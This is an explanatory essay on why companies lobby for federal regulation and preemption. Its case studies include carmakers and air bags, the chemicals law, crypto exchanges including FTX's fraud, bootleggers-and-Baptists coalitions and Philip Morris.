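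After accepting a federal regulator, carmakers spent most of the next two decades fighting its most important rule, a requirement for air bags. Few Americans wore seat belts, and air bags would protect even those who didn't. The government proposed requiring air bags in 1969. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's chairman and president, complained to President Nixon in person. The government then let carmakers substitute a device that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it.

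GM offered air bags on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. In 1977 the Carter administration required automatic protection, by air bags or self-fastening belts, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981. State Farm, which as an insurer had to pay for injuries, challenged the cancellation. In 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and held that the government had not justified cancelling the rule.

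In 1984 the government issued a new rule but said it would drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The car makers then financed a campaign for such laws. They had valued one national standard in 1966, but now they lobbied state by state because enough state laws would end the federal rule.

The campaign did not get the rule dropped. Chrysler, by then under Iacocca, began making driver's air bags standard in 1988 and advertised them heavily, and in 1991 Congress required air bags in all new cars by the 1998 models. Even the 1984 rule shielded carmakers from some lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving an air bag out of a 1987 car, because the rule had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of protection and a successful lawsuit would have taken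 that choice away.

The regulator has since become more accommodating. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) find that the industry has accepted this approach without litigation, but they leave open whether it improves safety much.

### California's standards and driverless cars

California needs a waiver from the EPA for each new set of emissions standards. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones, but they can't write their own. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine rounds of standards under this arrangement, with the federal government typically following California within a year or two. Car makers therefore face two sets of emissions rules at most.

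In 2019 the first Trump administration revoked the waiver for California's greenhouse gas and electric-car rules. Legal Planet's *Members of Congress Oppose Trump Administration’s Attempt to Revoke California’s Clean Car* (2020) notes that the industry was divided over this. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had agreed with California on a compromise standard for the whole country, while GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the administration in court. Both groups could say they wanted one national standard, but they disagreed about how strict it should be and perhaps about which government would win.

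California later required a rising share of new cars to produce no exhaust emissions, reaching 100% in 2035. Congress cancelled the waiver for this rule in June 2025, with the support of the carmakers' main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. California challenged the cancellation in court and meanwhile let carmakers certify their cars to older state standards or to federal ones.

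In March 2026 the federal government sued to have California's carbon dioxide standards and electric-car requirements declared unlawful. Its complaint, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), says these rules "create a patchwork of inconsistent regulation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, supports this argument. Its *Amicus Brief United States v. CARB* says the Chamber's members benefit greatly from uniform federal rules.

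"Patchwork" is a strong word for two standards, and a carmaker can often meet both by building every car to the stricter one. The complaint has more force against sales quotas, which no single design can satisfy because compliance depends on what customers in each state choose to buy. But a federal quota as strict as California's would also remove the inconsistency, and the Alliance was not asking for one.

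Companies developing driverless cars have asked for federal preemption too. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate did not pass it. In April 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a policy meant to lead to a single national standard, and House members took up a new bill in early 2026. Existing federal standards cover equipment such as mirrors and brakes but barely address how well software must drive. If Congress barred state rules before federal regulators had written a driving standard, companies would gain uniformity mainly because no government was regulating how well the software drives.

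### The chemicals law of 1976

For decades, the federal Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) rarely constrained chemical companies or the states. DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had told a senior vice-president, Richard Heckert, to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the law. Maxwell and Briscoe quote Shapiro as later saying it was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it.

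The Act required a company to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and to hand over the data it already had. Most notices contained no safety tests. In practice, the Act demanded much less than Maxwell and Briscoe describe, which is extensive testing of new chemicals before sale. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without review.

To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a federal court overturned most of it. In the Act's first forty years the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

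TSCA's preemption clause generally displaced state restrictions on a chemical only after the EPA had regulated it. Because the EPA rarely did so, companies faced few federal restrictions, but states remained free to impose their own.

### Pressure from states, shops and Europe

States began to use that freedom in the 2000s. Several banned certain flame retardants. In 2008 Maine and Washington passed laws that would require makers of children's products to report harmful ingredients, and in 2009 Minnesota banned bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastic, from baby bottles. Large retailers also set restrictions. Walmart stopped selling baby bottles made with BPA and later asked suppliers to remove a list of other chemicals from household products.

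The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, required companies to supply safety data before selling a chemical in Europe. For companies that exported there, an American law requiring similar data would add less to their costs than it would have before REACH.

In an early case, the chemical industry sought a federal rule on BPA to settle a dispute in the states. In 2011 the American Chemistry Council, the trade association behind Responsible Care, asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop permitting BPA in baby bottles. The association still maintained that BPA was safe, but manufacturers had already stopped using it in bottles, and the association said that confusion about this was distracting consumers and state legislators. The agency agreed in 2012. The rule cost the companies almost nothing and gave legislators one less reason to debate BPA.

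The association had published its principles for a new chemicals law in 2009, and it supported the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA in June 2016. The House approved the final bill by 403 votes to 12. Many environmental groups had wanted a stronger EPA for years, though some objected to the bill's limits on states. DeShazo calls such a convergence of interests "the regulatory sweet spot".

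Convergence does not guarantee a law, however. DeShazo's article used the phrase for climate policy and predicted that federal legislation with tradable emissions permits would come soon, but Congress never passed it.

### What the 2016 Act preempts

The Act expanded the EPA's powers and duties. The agency must now review existing chemicals in order of priority and judge their risks without considering cost. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can sell it. The Act removed the requirement that the agency choose the least burdensome remedy. Companies now pay fees towards the cost of the reviews.

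In exchange, companies got preemption that depends on how far the EPA has gone with each chemical.

| What the EPA has done | What a state may do about the chemical |
|---|---|
| Not begun a review, or given the chemical low priority | Restrict it |
| Published the scope of a high-priority review | Enforce existing restrictions, but generally add no new ones for now |
| Found no unreasonable risk | Not restrict the uses and risks that the EPA reviewed |
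| Put a final restriction into effect | Not restrict the uses and risks that the EPA's rule covers, except by an identical rule |

The bar on new state restrictions during a review is called the pause. It ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses the deadline, so the agency cannot block the states indefinitely by working slowly. Under the Act's deadlines, the pause should last no more than about three years. It did not apply to the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed.

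States kept the restrictions they had imposed on particular chemicals before 22 April 2016. They also kept the power to act under any state law in force on 31 August 2003. This exception covers California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States can still require companies to report or disclose information that federal law does not demand, and can generally regulate chemicals under their laws on air, water and waste. A state can apply for a waiver, and the EPA must exempt a state from the pause if the state began acting early enough. The Act leaves injured people free to sue under state law.

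Preemption therefore takes effect only after the EPA acts, which gave companies a reason to want a working agency. This is the main difference from a bill that simply forbids state regulation. But companies have gotten less uniformity than they hoped for. For example, Maine and Minnesota have passed broad bans on products containing PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals. The 2016 Act does not displace those bans because the EPA has not evaluated PFAS as a group under TSCA.

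### Rewriting the bargain

Ten years after the Lautenberg Act, the chemical industry is seeking changes to what it conceded in that law. House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026 that would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns the EPA could raise about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The American Chemistry Council said the bill could help restore predictable, science-based reviews, as Chemical Processing's *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (2026) reported.

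The EPA must currently consider every use of a chemical that is intended, known or "reasonably foreseen". The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would limit the last group to uses foreseen "as more likely than not". The EPA's review could then exclude a misuse that the agency thought had a 30% chance of happening. Under the 2016 preemption clause, states could still restrict any use that the EPA had left out. A narrower review would therefore give companies less protection from state law, unless Congress rewrote that clause too.

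According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the committee's hearing on 22 January included Dimitri Karakitsos, a lawyer who had worked on the 2016 Act as a Senate aide, and a vice-president of the American Chemistry Council. Republicans and Democrats disagreed completely about whether the draft would help or harm industry and public health (Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law*, 2026). Senate Republicans published their own draft in February, and environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026).

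Business groups present the changes as fixes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) praises the aims of the 2016 Act and criticizes its implementation, particularly at the EPA. Companies have a legitimate complaint about delay, because the agency often misses its 90-day target for reviewing a new chemical. But more staff could shorten the reviews without narrowing what they cover. Support for the narrower definition suggests that companies also want the agency to find fewer risks.

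### A floor or a ceiling

A federal *floor* is a minimum standard that states may exceed, and a *ceiling* is a maximum that they may not. A firm that only wants to bind careless rivals can accept a floor, but one that wants relief from a patchwork of state laws needs a ceiling, or at least a rule that states cannot vary. A request for preemption therefore does not by itself show that a firm wants weaker regulation. The car maker in the example would support a ceiling stricter than the average state law.

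Comparing the proposed federal standard with the strictest state law it would displace is more revealing. If the federal standard is at least as strict, the firm is accepting strict rules in exchange for uniformity. If it is weaker, and the firm could already have lawfully sold one product in every state, the firm gains only from the weaker standard. Carmakers' support for cancelling California's waiver in 2025 is closer to the second case than their acceptance of the 1965 emissions law, whose first standards were modelled on California's.

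The timing of preemption also matters. Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, treat preemption as a way of dividing decisions between the federal government and the states. Under the 1966 and 2016 Acts, states mostly lose their authority to regulate once a federal agency has made a decision or is working towards one under a deadline. A bill that preempts state law immediately and leaves the federal standard for later gives companies what they want before they have accepted any obligation, so they have little reason to help the agency finish its work.

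Legislators can also offer to let states adopt and enforce a rule identical to the federal one, as both of those Acts do. An identical rule requires no new designs or parts, so a firm that wants uniformity has little reason to refuse. A firm that refuses probably expects federal enforcement to be weak.

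## Asking for rules to win trust: cryptocurrency exchanges

Car makers and chemical companies asked Congress for national laws mainly to escape state ones. American cryptocurrency exchanges complained about a patchwork of state licences too in 2021 and 2022, but they also wanted federal regulation because they expected it to bring them customers, as the inspection stamp had done for the Chicago meatpackers.

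An exchange runs a market in digital tokens such as Bitcoin and usually holds its customers' money and tokens. Customers can see a balance but cannot tell whether the exchange still has the assets. Banks and large investors cannot tell either, and may also be wary of a company whose legal position is unclear. In his *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), the founder of FTX, then one of the world's largest exchanges, told a Senate committee that gaps in regulation had kept many institutions and other investors out of the American market. FTX estimated that about 95% of trading happened on platforms outside the United States.

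A company that wants to be regulated may also hope to choose its regulator. The SEC regulates securities, which are shares, bonds and similar investments. The much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other contracts based on the price of commodities such as wheat. It has little authority over *spot markets*, where people buy the commodity itself for immediate delivery. In December 2022, nobody had settled which tokens were securities. At a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing that month, published as *Why Congress Needs to Act*, a senator explained that the spot market for tokens that were not securities, including Bitcoin, had no federal regulator.

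### Coinbase's petition

The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, thought that most tokens were securities and invited exchanges to "come in and register". Coinbase, a large American exchange, replied with a formal *Petition for Rulemaking* (July 2022), which asked the SEC to define which tokens were securities and to write new rules for trading them. Coinbase argued that some existing rules could not work for tokens and that others were needlessly burdensome. For example, the rules on holding customers' assets were written for trades that took two days to complete and passed through several intermediaries, whereas a token can change hands almost at once.

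Coinbase was therefore asking for permission to do new business as well as for restrictions. It said it did not trade tokens that were securities but would consider doing so under suitable rules. It also denied that most tokens were securities, so a definition that matched its view would have kept most of its existing business outside the SEC's jurisdiction. In October 2021 it had proposed a new framework with a single regulator for all digital assets.

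The petition includes a version of the levelling motive. Coinbase warned that unclear rules invited "those least committed to regulatory compliance" to exploit them, and complained that the SEC had investigated some companies while ignoring others with nearly identical products. But Coinbase also had a more immediate reason to argue that the rules were unclear, because it was under investigation itself. *Coinbase files legal challenge to push SEC to write rules on crypto* (Lang, 2023) reports that in the same month Coinbase disclosed that the SEC was investigating how it chose tokens to list and some of its products that paid a return. Some of Coinbase's technical objections were still reasonable, but the SEC was already offering regulation, and Coinbase was objecting to the terms.

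### The bill that FTX supported

FTX preferred the CFTC as its regulator. Its main exchange, FTX.com, was based in the Bahamas and did not accept American customers. A separate company, FTX US, served about a million Americans. In *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2021), Bankman-Fried acknowledged to a House committee that the industry had "irresponsible actors" but said FTX was not one of them. He said American regulators already supervised FTX to the highest standards and that FTX would prefer a single federal regime. Two months later he asked the Senate to give the CFTC authority over spot trading in tokens that were not securities, and offered to help pay for the oversight.

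He reused much of his text for both hearings but changed his explanation of FTX's rapid growth. In December he attributed it to the company's focus on customers and reliability. In February he added "compliance and regulation" to the list, in effect telling senators that regulation was good for FTX's business.

Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman then wrote the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act (DCCPA), which would have given the CFTC the authority FTX wanted it to have. Exchanges would have had to register, keep records for five years and appoint a compliance officer. According to CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022), the bill would also have prohibited exchanges from mixing customers' funds with their own. Exchanges could have invested customers' funds only in US Treasury securities and other safe assets that the CFTC approved.

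The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, testified for the bill. He also met Bankman-Fried ten times about a separate FTX application to the agency. The head of the Blockchain Association, a trade group, told Fortune (2022) that Bankman-Fried and FTX were the "driving force" behind the bill.

### The attack from decentralised finance

Many of the bill's opponents worked in decentralised finance, or DeFi, which uses software on a shared digital ledger to let people trade directly with one another. On a DeFi service such as Uniswap, no company needs to hold the customers' assets. Critics argued that such services could not meet requirements designed for a company with records and a compliance officer, so the bill would effectively ban them. The services' customers would then have to use exchanges like FTX.

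One advocate, who uses the pseudonym PaperImperium, accused the established exchanges of "trying to pull up the ladder behind them", as reported in The Block's *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill*. Bankman-Fried made this charge of raising rivals' costs more plausible in October 2022, when he published proposed standards for the industry. They would have required websites that give ordinary Americans access to DeFi services to be licensed or registered, according to Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Proposes ‘Respect’ for OFAC in Crypto Regulatory Framework*. The Defiant's *SBF's Industry Standards Would Be Onerous for DeFi* objected that start-ups did not have the resources to comply.

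The bill may have been milder than its critics feared. A draft that leaked that autumn exempted people who only develop or publish software. Gabriel Shapiro, the lawyer who posted it online, thought the wording could even help DeFi. The critics also had a stake in the outcome, because if the law bound only exchanges, DeFi services could attract customers by avoiding the cost of compliance.

Both sides assumed that FTX could easily meet the bill's requirements. In fact, the ban on mixing funds would have been ruinous for it.

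### What FTX was doing with its customers' money

On 2 November 2022 a balance sheet leaked from Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers began withdrawing their money from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for schemes that included taking more than $8 billion from customers, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

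The prosecutors set out the trial evidence in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). FTX had told some customers to pay their deposits into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. Bankman-Fried also had FTX's software changed so that Alameda's account could go below zero, with a credit line of $65 billion. Other customers could not run negative balances, because FTX automatically sold their holdings if their losses grew too large.

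Bankman-Fried began misusing customers' money before he asked Congress for customer protection. In 2021 he used customer deposits to help buy back FTX shares from a competitor, Binance. Between late 2021 and early 2022, when he testified to both committees, he directed billions of dollars of spending that drew on customers' money. In February 2022 he told the Senate that FTX kept enough liquid assets to return customers' property on request and protected it against misuse. By September, Alameda was borrowing about $13.7 billion from FTX's customers.

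He also used FTX's regulated status to discourage customers from leaving. On 7 November, during the run on the exchange, he wrote on Twitter that FTX was "heavily regulated, even when that slows us down". The day before, he had written in an internal document that FTX could cover only about a third of its customers' remaining assets.

Prosecutors said that Alameda, and ultimately FTX's customers, paid for more than $100 million in political donations, partly to help pass legislation favourable to FTX, including on how the government would oversee it. Bankman-Fried did not stand trial for the donations because the Bahamas had not extradited him on that charge. But the judge admitted evidence about them, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law.

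### What a request for rules can signal

FTX consistently supported regulation. Bankman-Fried asked for it in 2021, before the DCCPA existed, and repeated the request to different audiences for almost a year. Tracing a firm's position over time, as Broockman recommends, can show whether it wants a rule, but not whether it already behaves as the rule would require.

A careless exchange may also ask for rules. Suppose that publicly supporting a bill brings an exchange 10 in extra business, because customers take the support as a sign of honesty. If the bill passes, a careful exchange will have to spend 5 to comply, while a careless one that has spent its customers' money will have to find 100 to replace it. If either exchange's support makes the bill 5 percentage points more likely to pass, the careful one adds 0.25 to its expected costs and the careless one adds 5. Both still come out ahead,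 so both support the bill, and their support doesn't help customers tell which one is honest. The careless exchange would stay quiet only if its support raised the chance of passage by more than 10 percentage points.

FTX's support probably did not raise the chance that much in 2022. That autumn, a lobbyist told The Block that the bill was unlikely to pass in the next several months. FTX could therefore gain trust from the proposal straight away and would have to comply only later, if at all. Bankman-Fried may also have hoped to repay the money first, or to have a sympathetic regulator. A few days after the bankruptcy, he told Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, that his talk of good regulation had been public relations. He had little reputation left to protect by then, but he was also angry with regulators, so the remark does not prove what he had wanted a year earlier.

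Submitting to inspection is a better signal than asking for it, because inspection immediately hurts a firm with something to hide. FTX's group owned LedgerX, an American derivatives business that the CFTC already supervised. LedgerX stayed out of bankruptcy while about 130 related companies went in, and Behnam credited the CFTC's oversight, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022). He had an interest in saying so, since he was asking Congress for more authority. LedgerX was also a safer business because its customers had to put up the full value of their contracts in advance. Still, an American regulator was checking customers' money at LedgerX, and Bankman-Fried left that part of his group alone.

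Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says* reported that Behnam also said the DCCPA could have prevented the disaster. This is less certain, because although the bill prohibited what FTX had done, FTX.com was a foreign exchange that did not serve Americans, and the CFTC might have been unable to inspect it. FTX had also given regulators in the Bahamas a written policy promising to keep customers' assets separate from its own, so a rule against mixing funds would have helped only if somebody had checked the accounts against the assets.

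One fraud does not show that most firms asking for regulation are dishonest. Coinbase asked for new rules in the same year and has had no such collapse. But an outsider could not have told the two companies apart by reading their requests.

### Enforcement and a change of president

The DCCPA did not become law. In March 2023 the SEC's staff told Coinbase they intended to recommend enforcement action against it, and in April the company went to court to force the SEC to answer its petition. The SEC sued Coinbase that June. It later rejected the petition, and Gensler maintained that existing law was adequate (statement in Blockworks, *SEC denies Coinbase’s petition for rulemaking*). Coinbase challenged the refusal and accused the agency of "regulation by enforcement", Blockworks reported.

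After President Trump took office in 2025, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, became the agency's chairman. The exchanges now had a friendly regulator, but they kept lobbying for a law. A later president could appoint another chairman like Gensler, but a statute would be much harder to reverse. For the same reason, the industry's critics feared that a law would make a lenient approach permanent.

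Congress dealt first with stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and Trump signed it on 18 July 2025 (Fintech and Digital Assets' *The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025)). It was the first American law specifically about cryptocurrency. Companies that issue stablecoins for payments will need a licence and must publish the contents of their reserves every month. If an issuer fails, holders have priority over other creditors. Issuers may not pay interest to holders (ArentFox Schiff's *GENIUS Act Ushers in New Era for US Stablecoin Regulation*). The Act takes effect by January 2027 (Covington's *The GENIUS Act* (2025)).

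FTX's proposal had been stricter in one respect. It would have required daily statements of what backed each stablecoin, though from the issuers and not from exchanges like FTX.

The industry also valued the new law as recognition. Trump called the signing "a massive validation" (Axios, *Trump takes victory lap over signing stablecoin bill he championed*, 2025). The Associated Press reported that the industry had "spent heavily to strengthen its legitimacy and political might" (Kim and Suderman, *Trump signs new stablecoin regulations into law*, 2025).

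### The Clarity Act

The exchanges mainly wanted a law for the rest of the market. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would give most of the oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the SEC. Coinbase, other crypto companies and Trump supported it. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, said in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Opponents thought the bill was too lenient and saw the choice of the CFTC, the smaller agency, as a way to avoid scrutiny, which industry executives denied.

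By July 2026 the bill had stalled in the Senate over ethics, DeFi and returns on stablecoins, according to *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026). The dispute over returns set crypto companies against banks, because a stablecoin that pays a return competes with bank deposits. *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) described relations with banks as the centre of the fight just before the vote.

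On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to take up the bill, 11 short of the 60 votes the motion needed. Most of the opposition came from Democrats. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading supporter of the bill, said in October that Democrats had rejected protections for customers' funds. However, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that senators never voted on those provisions separately. A senator could have supported strict rules on customers' money but voted against the motion because of the bill's choice of regulator.

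Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November (EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026)). Meanwhile, banks and exchanges are looking to the SEC and CFTC to settle the questions Congress left open, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

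## Firms and reformers on the same side: theory, statistics and tobacco

FTX had its own reasons for backing the same bill as senators who wanted to protect its customers. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", Bruce Yandle's phrase. In 1976 Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, and expected to teach regulators about supply and demand. He found that company representatives did not always oppose the costly rules he was trying to remove, and some were afraid he would succeed.

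*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how firms and reformers can support the same rule for different reasons, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

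Yandle put the argument more strongly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), claiming that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, while the bootleggers supply money, which they can afford because they expect to profit from the rule. Once the law passes, the Baptists also watch for violations, which protects the bootleggers' market at no cost to the bootleggers.

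The two groups do not want quite the same law. A Baptist might welcome a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger wants a ban only on legal sales. Yandle argues that the details usually suit the bootlegger, and his best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977. A power station could reduce its sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states or by installing scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have let each station choose the cheaper method, but Congress required every new coal-fired station to install scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This removed much of the reason to switch to western coal. The rule pleased producers of high-sulphur eastern coal and most environmental groups.

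### How a firm profits from a cost

Bootleggers gain because the law closes their competitors. A firm can also gain from a rule it has to obey itself. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a rival out. Predatory pricing loses money now for an uncertain reward later, whereas raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the price goes up. A mandatory product standard may shut out competitors while costing almost nothing to a firm that already meets it.

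Their test is whether the rule raises the price a firm can get for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own unit cost. They had in mind one dominant firm and many small ones, but the test also works for the two firms in the first section. There, a rule that costs A 1 per unit and B 3 per unit changes their profits from 16 each to about 18.8 for A and 5.4 for B.

Suppose A at first keeps making 4 units. B pays 3 more per unit, so it cuts its output by half that amount, from 4 units to 2.5, and the price rises by 1.5. A pays only 1 more per unit, so it is already better off, and it gains a little more by expanding. Since the price rises by half of B's extra cost, A gains whenever its own extra cost is less than half of B's.

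A is less likely to gain from the rule if a third, foreign firm sells in the same market and doesn't have to comply. A then gains only if the rule costs it less than a third of what it costs B. If the rule costs A 1 and B 3, the foreign firm's presence eliminates A's gain.

A firm with the levelling motive needs its rivals' costs to rise only to its own level, whereas this strategy works only if they rise well beyond it. A subsidy helps to tell the two apart. Suppose the government pays half of B's cost, so that B bears 1.5 per unit instead of 3. A now earns about 14.7 under the rule. If A had been careless before, it would prefer to have no rule and earn 16. If it had been taking the precaution alone, at a profit of about 11.1, it would still want the rule. Amanda Kennard similarly proves in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that giving free pollution permits or other help to the firms with the highest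 costs can weaken regulation, because low-cost firms lose interest in lobbying for stricter rules.

Even without a subsidy, B loses almost four times as much from the rule as A gains, so A has good reason to seek reformers (the "Baptists") as allies.

The strategy usually raises the price customers pay. But Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that a rule may also make the product worth more to buyers, who could then be better off despite the higher price. A safety rule might do this, so a firm's selfish motive for supporting a rule does not by itself make the rule bad.

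### Which firms lobbied for climate regulation

Kennard tested the theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The House passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. She counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and publicly favoured it. In the supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard estimates that at least about 35% of the firms that lobbied on the bill wanted it to pass. About a third of the supporters were electric utilities.

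She could not observe what the bill would cost each firm, so she used location as a proxy. The bill would make electricity from coal more expensive, and firms in coal regions would suffer most. For each firm, she calculated the share of its competitors based in zip codes that relied heavily on coal power. A second measure used zip codes with coal reserves. Her data covered 8,216 listed American firms in 276 industries, but missing data reduced the first test to 531 firms and the second to about 2,700.

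On either measure, firms whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. When competitors' costs were one standard deviation above the average, a firm's chance of lobbying for the bill rose by about 70% of the base rate. Few firms lobbied for the bill, so this increase is small in absolute terms.

Kennard warns that this is only a correlation. Her measures also relied on where firms had their headquarters, and about 15 of the 100 randomly chosen firms she checked produced nothing there. She simulated errors of that size and concluded that they probably did not create the result.

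A firm's own location in a coal area made no clear difference to its position, which fits the theory less well. Kennard takes this as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But in the two-firm model, a firm's own cost affects its profit twice as much as its rival's cost does, so the effect of its own cost should have shown up in the data. Perhaps a zip code is too crude a measure of what a particular firm would pay.

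Individual companies fit the theory better. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, campaigned for the bill and ran nearly 70% of its smelting on hydroelectric power under long-term contracts. Its competitor Noranda bought electricity from a utility that burned mostly coal, and it threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement was harder on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Xcel's change of position is especially useful evidence because the company had already seen how the rule affected its market.

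### Liquor stores and churches

The original story about alcohol has a modern counterpart in Arkansas, where some counties are "dry", meaning that they ban alcohol sales. To hold a vote on ending the ban, campaigners need signatures from 38% of the county's registered voters. Groups on either side must disclose their spending. In *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, a study in the journal *Public Choice*, Jeremy Horpedahl used these disclosures to identify who was paying to keep counties dry. He found that most of the money came from liquor stores in neighbouring counties where sales were already legal. The Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas* (2014) describes one store owner who feared new competition if the bans ended.

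*Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (Horpedahl, 2020) reports at least 21 attempts to legalise alcohol sales after the state adopted the 38% rule in 1993. Ten reached the ballot, and all ten passed. Opponents therefore did best by stopping petitions before they reached the ballot, which requires lawyers.

In Sharp County in 2008, one committee raised about $18,000, nearly all from churches. Another raised $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the border in Missouri. Together they spent 94.5% of the money on legal fees, and the state's supreme court rejected enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor sellers did not take part, and a church group raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost. These figures are from *Not-So-Unlikely Coalitions* (Horpedahl, 2021).

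The two sides rarely worked together openly. A member of the Sharp County church group insisted that taking alcohol money was "always out of the question". But a pastor in Jacksonville, who had failed to raise enough money from local churches, admitted working with liquor stores. In Craighead County the stores paid $119,900 in 2014, but a local television station interviewed the head of a religious organisation as the opponent.

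Eleven counties legalised alcohol sales between 2006 and 2020, and liquor sellers funded a large campaign against legalisation in only one of them, Saline. The stores gave $157,500, while the other side received more than $700,000, mostly from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol itself. Horpedahl concludes that the churches often lose without the stores' money. However, the stores may have chosen to fight where the petition already looked weak. Churches also opposed legalisation nearly everywhere, so the record cannot show whether the stores could have won without them, and half of Yandle's claim remains untested.

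### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was the largest American cigarette company. In the late 1990s it began planning for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the industry was still fighting the agency in court. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* reports that a 1999 company presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions.

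Philip Morris had recently suffered heavy legal losses and a collapse in public opinion. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes the 1998 settlement, in which Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The lawsuits also forced companies to release internal documents, which researchers used to find out why Philip Morris wanted a regulator.

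McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded that supporting FDA regulation let Philip Morris present itself as a responsible maker of a risky product. A Tobacco Analysis blog post, *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), quotes their finding that a bad public image was hurting the company's share price, political influence and employee morale. According to UCSF (2005), where Malone worked, the company's own research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

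Philip Morris also had lawsuits in mind. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) quote a 1998 company legal paper proposing that adults continue to accept the "inherent risks of smoking" while the government made sure that manufacturers added no other risks and kept consumers informed. They read this as a plan to shift responsibility for warning smokers from the company to the state.

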